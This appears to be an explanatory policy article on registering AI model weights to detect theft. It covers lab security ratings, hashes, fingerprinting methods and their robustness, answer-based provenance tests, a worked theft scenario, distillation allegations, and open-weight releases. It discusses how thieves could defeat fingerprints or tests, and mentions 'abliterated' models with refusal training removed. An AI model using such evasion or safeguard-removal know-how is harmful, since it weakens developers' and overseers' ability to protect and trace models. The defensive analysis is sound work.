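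Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that companies and governments needed to keep working together. In a risk report in August, it had already acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods. It also said no leading developer had reached the level required, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). According to the Greek news site Newsit, OpenAI told the Financial Times that protecting its models was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of defence, including AI.

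The rating is probably about right, although the newspaper's two sources are anonymous. Anthropic's admission is fairly strong evidence, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, similarly estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level two and approaching level three, and that perhaps a few had begun on level four. But RAND intended the levels as guidance, not a formal standard, so two assessors could reasonably rate the same company differently. A low rating also doesn't show that anyone has stolen anything, as newmoney's *Financial Times* points out.

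Some of OpenAI's security measures go well beyond an ordinary company's. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers disconnected from the internet. It also blocked all other internet connections unless someone had specifically approved them, according to Babel's account of the *FT* report. Rosen says that stronger protection would mean isolating more systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees near the weights, all of which could slow research. Companies competing to release the next model therefore have a reason to delay these measures. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the laboratories should be required to do more.

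If these ratings are accurate, leading developers can probably keep out most criminals but not the most capable states. A registry would therefore be most useful if it helped against states, but they are also the least likely to let anyone see a stolen copy.

### What a hash proves

One simple way to register a model without handing over its weights is to record a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the whole file. The code is often 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

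If a developer gives the registry a hash in January, an inspector can later hash the developer's file and confirm that it is the registered model. The entry also shows that the developer had those exact weights in January, because the developer couldn't have produced the hash without them and the registry recorded the date. That could help in court if a thief later claimed to have trained the model himself.

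A hash is a poor way to find a stolen copy because it matches only if the file is unchanged. If a thief changes one number out of a trillion, the model will behave almost exactly as before, but the hash will be completely different. A thief may also change the hash without meaning to, because people often store weights at lower precision so that a model runs on fewer chips.

Honest developers change their files too. If a company updates its model every week and keeps both a full and a compressed version of each update, it produces 104 hashes a year. The registry would have to accept all of them or specify which changes are too small to report.

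### Fingerprints planted in a model

A model fingerprint is meant to survive changes that alter the hash. Some developers plant one by training a model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it probably descends from the marked one.

How long a fingerprint lasts depends on the method. *KinGuard* (2026) gave several fingerprinted models a modest amount of further training on public datasets. One older kind of fingerprint, Chain&Hash, disappeared entirely, and another became unreliable. The paper's own method, which teaches the model a body of knowledge instead of separate questions and answers, survived better. When the researchers blended a fingerprinted model with one specialised in mathematics, the new fingerprint remained detectable nearly 100% of the time, while the two older ones quickly disappeared.

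*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tested a different way of adding the mark. Most of its fingerprinted models kept the mark after further training on either general instructions or medical conversations, and the mark also survived storage at lower precision.

These results are encouraging, but each paper tested its own method, and researchers have an incentive to choose tests that their method passes. Chain&Hash presumably looked promising too when its inventors proposed it. Thieves could learn to remove a single planted fingerprint within a few years, so a registry would be safer using several and letting outside researchers try to erase them before anyone relies on them.

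A developer also has to plant the mark before the theft. But it could plant a different mark in each authorised copy. If Meta had done this with the copies of LLaMA it gave researchers, and the mark had survived, Meta could have told from the posted file whose copy it was.

### Fingerprints from the weights themselves

Other methods measure features that a model already has instead of planting new ones. *SELF* (2025) compares mathematical properties of the weights. It recognised all six models that other people had made by further training Meta's seven-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B, whereas an older method missed some.

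*AttnDiff* (2026) fingerprints a model by which parts of a prompt it pays attention to. The researchers tested the method on pruned models, from which a developer has deleted some of the weights to make them cheaper to run. The fingerprints of the original and pruned models still had a similarity of at least 0.988, where 1 is a perfect match. Fingerprinting methods that compare the weights directly failed when the pruning was heavy.

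Direct comparison has other weaknesses. *FNF* (2026) explains that someone can rearrange and rescale a model's weights without changing its answers, so two copies of the same model can look unrelated. The paper's own method still recognised the shared origin. A developer can also reuse weights in a model of a different shape. For example, the developers of the openly available SOLAR-10.7B started with the weights of Mistral-7B and expanded the model from 32 layers to 48.

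All three methods need access to the inside of the suspect model. They would suit an inspection, or a case in which police have seized a computer, but a thief who only sells the model's answers over the internet would not provide that access.

### Tests that need only the model's answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test for this situation. They give two models the same random prompts and record the first token (a word or part of a word) that each model produces. The similarity of the two models is

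μ = number of prompts with the same first token / total number of prompts

Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also compares the suspect with several control models that are not its ancestors. It reports a match only if the suspect agrees with its supposed parent significantly more often than with each control.

Suppose a suspect agrees with the supposed parent on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts, or 40%, and with the closest control on 1,050, or 35%. The standard error of the difference is about 1.25 percentage points, so the five-point gap is four standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 30,000 tries. With only 300 prompts, the same percentages would be 1.3 standard errors apart, too few to count as a match.

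Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and four billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches it reported were correct. When the researchers named a suspected parent in advance, almost every match was correct. A developer checking whether somebody is selling its model could also name the parent in advance.

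Using more prompts did not always improve the test. It found more of the real descendants, but also became more sensitive to similarities with other causes, such as two developers using much the same training data. The choice of controls mattered even more. On the more varied set of models, over 90% of the reported matches were wrong when the test used four randomly chosen controls. If all the controls are general chatbots, for example, two unrelated medical models may look like parent and child because both know medicine.

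*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes a related method, which searches for prompts that a model and its descendants answer in the same way. Using only the answers, it recognised 94% of the models that other people had made by further training Llama-3-8B, and 88% of those made from Mistral-7B. After storage at lower precision, it recognised 88% for Llama and 97% for Mistral. It wrongly flagged none of the unrelated models in the Llama tests, and 0.6% in the Mistral test at lower precision.

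Whether a false-match rate of 0.6% is acceptable depends on how many models a registry checks. If developers registered 500 new models a year, the test would produce about three false matches, and an inspector could ask to see the weights in each case. If the registry searched a million models on the internet, the test would produce about 6,000 false matches and perhaps find only a handful of stolen models.

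Checking new registrations is therefore the more practical use. The registry could store each registered model's answers to a set of secret prompts and compare every new model's answers with them, without holding any weights. This would help catch someone who registers a stolen model as an improved version of an open one. If the model resembled a competitor's closed model much more closely than the open model it was supposedly based on, the registry would have reason to question the registrant. The prompts would have to stay secret, since a thief who knew them could train the copy to answer differently. They would therefore be another target for hackers in the register.

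Nearly all of these experiments have two limits. The models were small, mostly with about ten billion parameters or fewer, and a frontier model may have a hundred times as many. Larger models may be easier or harder to recognise, and nobody outside the laboratories can readily find out. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that whoever altered the model wasn't trying to beat their test, but a well-funded thief probably would be.

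### One theft, followed through a registry

A strict registry might require each developer to deposit a hash of its model and fingerprints for recognising it, list every authorised copy, confirm the list monthly, and report any theft within five days of learning of it. A developer that joins in January with a one-terabyte model might find that it has ten copies, including a few that researchers made for experiments and forgot to delete.

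The registry may help most before any theft has happened. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among 38 ways attackers could steal weights, and recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 18% with ten copies and 8% with four. The risks aren't independent in practice, because the same employees and passwords may protect several copies. But deleting forgotten copies takes little effort and almost certainly helps.

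A developer could draw up such a list without a government registry, and a well-run company would already have one. A registry adds an outside check that the list exists and is complete. The US requirement to report who possessed a model's weights, since revoked, might have developed into such a check.

In May an intruder takes over a contractor's account and copies the model from one of the four remaining sites. In June the developer truthfully confirms that all four copies are in place with the correct hashes.

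In July an engineer reading old network logs notices that a terabyte left the site in May. Without those logs, the developer would not have known about the theft and would have had no duty to report it. The developer reports the theft, so officials can warn other companies that employ the same contractor. Investigators can look up who had access to the stolen copy, which gives them a short list of people to interview.

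If a thief posts the model online, as somebody did with LLaMA, the hash or a fingerprint will identify it within hours. Websites can then remove it, but they can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

If a thief sells access to the stolen model, the developer can buy an account and run a test like the one by Nikolić and colleagues. A match, together with the dated hash in the registry, could persuade a court or the cloud company renting him chips to shut him down. The registry would work quite well against this thief because he has to let strangers use the model to make money.

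If the thief works for a foreign intelligence service and runs the model privately abroad, the registry can do almost nothing more. Inspectors have no file to hash, and the developer has no website where it can question the model. A register of chips is also unlikely to expose him, because he needs so few. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the whole model, and two ordinary servers contain 16. Running the model would also be cheap. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. By comparison, GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

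Even then, it is better for the victim's government to know about the theft. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, officials could have the developer run its own copy on important systems and fix the flaws it finds before the thief uses them. But a government could get this benefit by requiring reports of thefts, without keeping a list of copies.

### Copying abilities without the weights

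A competitor can also imitate a model without breaking in. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Companies often do this lawfully to make smaller versions of their own models. But a company can also send a competitor's chatbot a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies.

In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six China-based AI companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the alleged targets. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. These allegations come from a competitor and from the agencies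 of a rival government, so they shouldn't be treated as established facts.

If the allegations are true, a registry of weights would not have recorded any of it. Every authorised copy stayed where it was, and the new models have their own weights, so no hash would match. Methods that compare weights shouldn't find a match either, unless the companies also started from copied weights.

A model trained on Claude's replies, a practice called distillation, will tend to sound like Claude, so a test that compares the two models' answers might show a match even if no weights were stolen. This could lead to a false accusation of theft. To tell distillation from theft, a developer that found a close match would need to examine the other model's weights, and the company that made that model would have little reason to allow it.

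The developer's own records of who opened which accounts and what they asked are the most useful here. RAND's third security level includes a limit on queries from one account. This slows distillation, but a company with many accounts can still collect a great deal of the model's output.

Know-how is even harder to register. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five levels to the techniques behind AI models. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but techniques are in documents, messages and employees' heads, and can leak in a conversation. The paper cites an estimate that better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, somebody who stole two years of progress could train an equivalent model with an eighth of the computing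 power they would otherwise need, without stealing the weights.

### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND says that securing particular copies then has no value. A registry could record who published the model and when, but it could not list everyone who has it, and none of those people would have stolen it.

Registering a hash would still be modestly useful, because people who download an open model could check that nobody had altered it on the way. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the site could compare its files with hashes kept elsewhere, which the intruder could not have changed.

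Hashes would be less useful for tracking what people do with open models. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means that somebody has removed the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Each altered model has a new hash. A fingerprint could often show officials which original an altered model came from, but not who was using it, since the publisher allowed people to download and modify the weights.

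Governments could in principle forbid the release of the most capable models. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to. They argued that open models help defenders and make flaws easier to find and fix. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought it at least as likely that they make safeguards harder to develop.

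Open models also affect how long a closed model is worth guarding. The Chinese company Moonshot says that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic overall, but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. If open models match a closed model 12 months after its release, someone who steals the closed model on its first day has at most a year's advantage over people who wait. If the developer takes 18 months to discover the theft, that advantage will already have ended.
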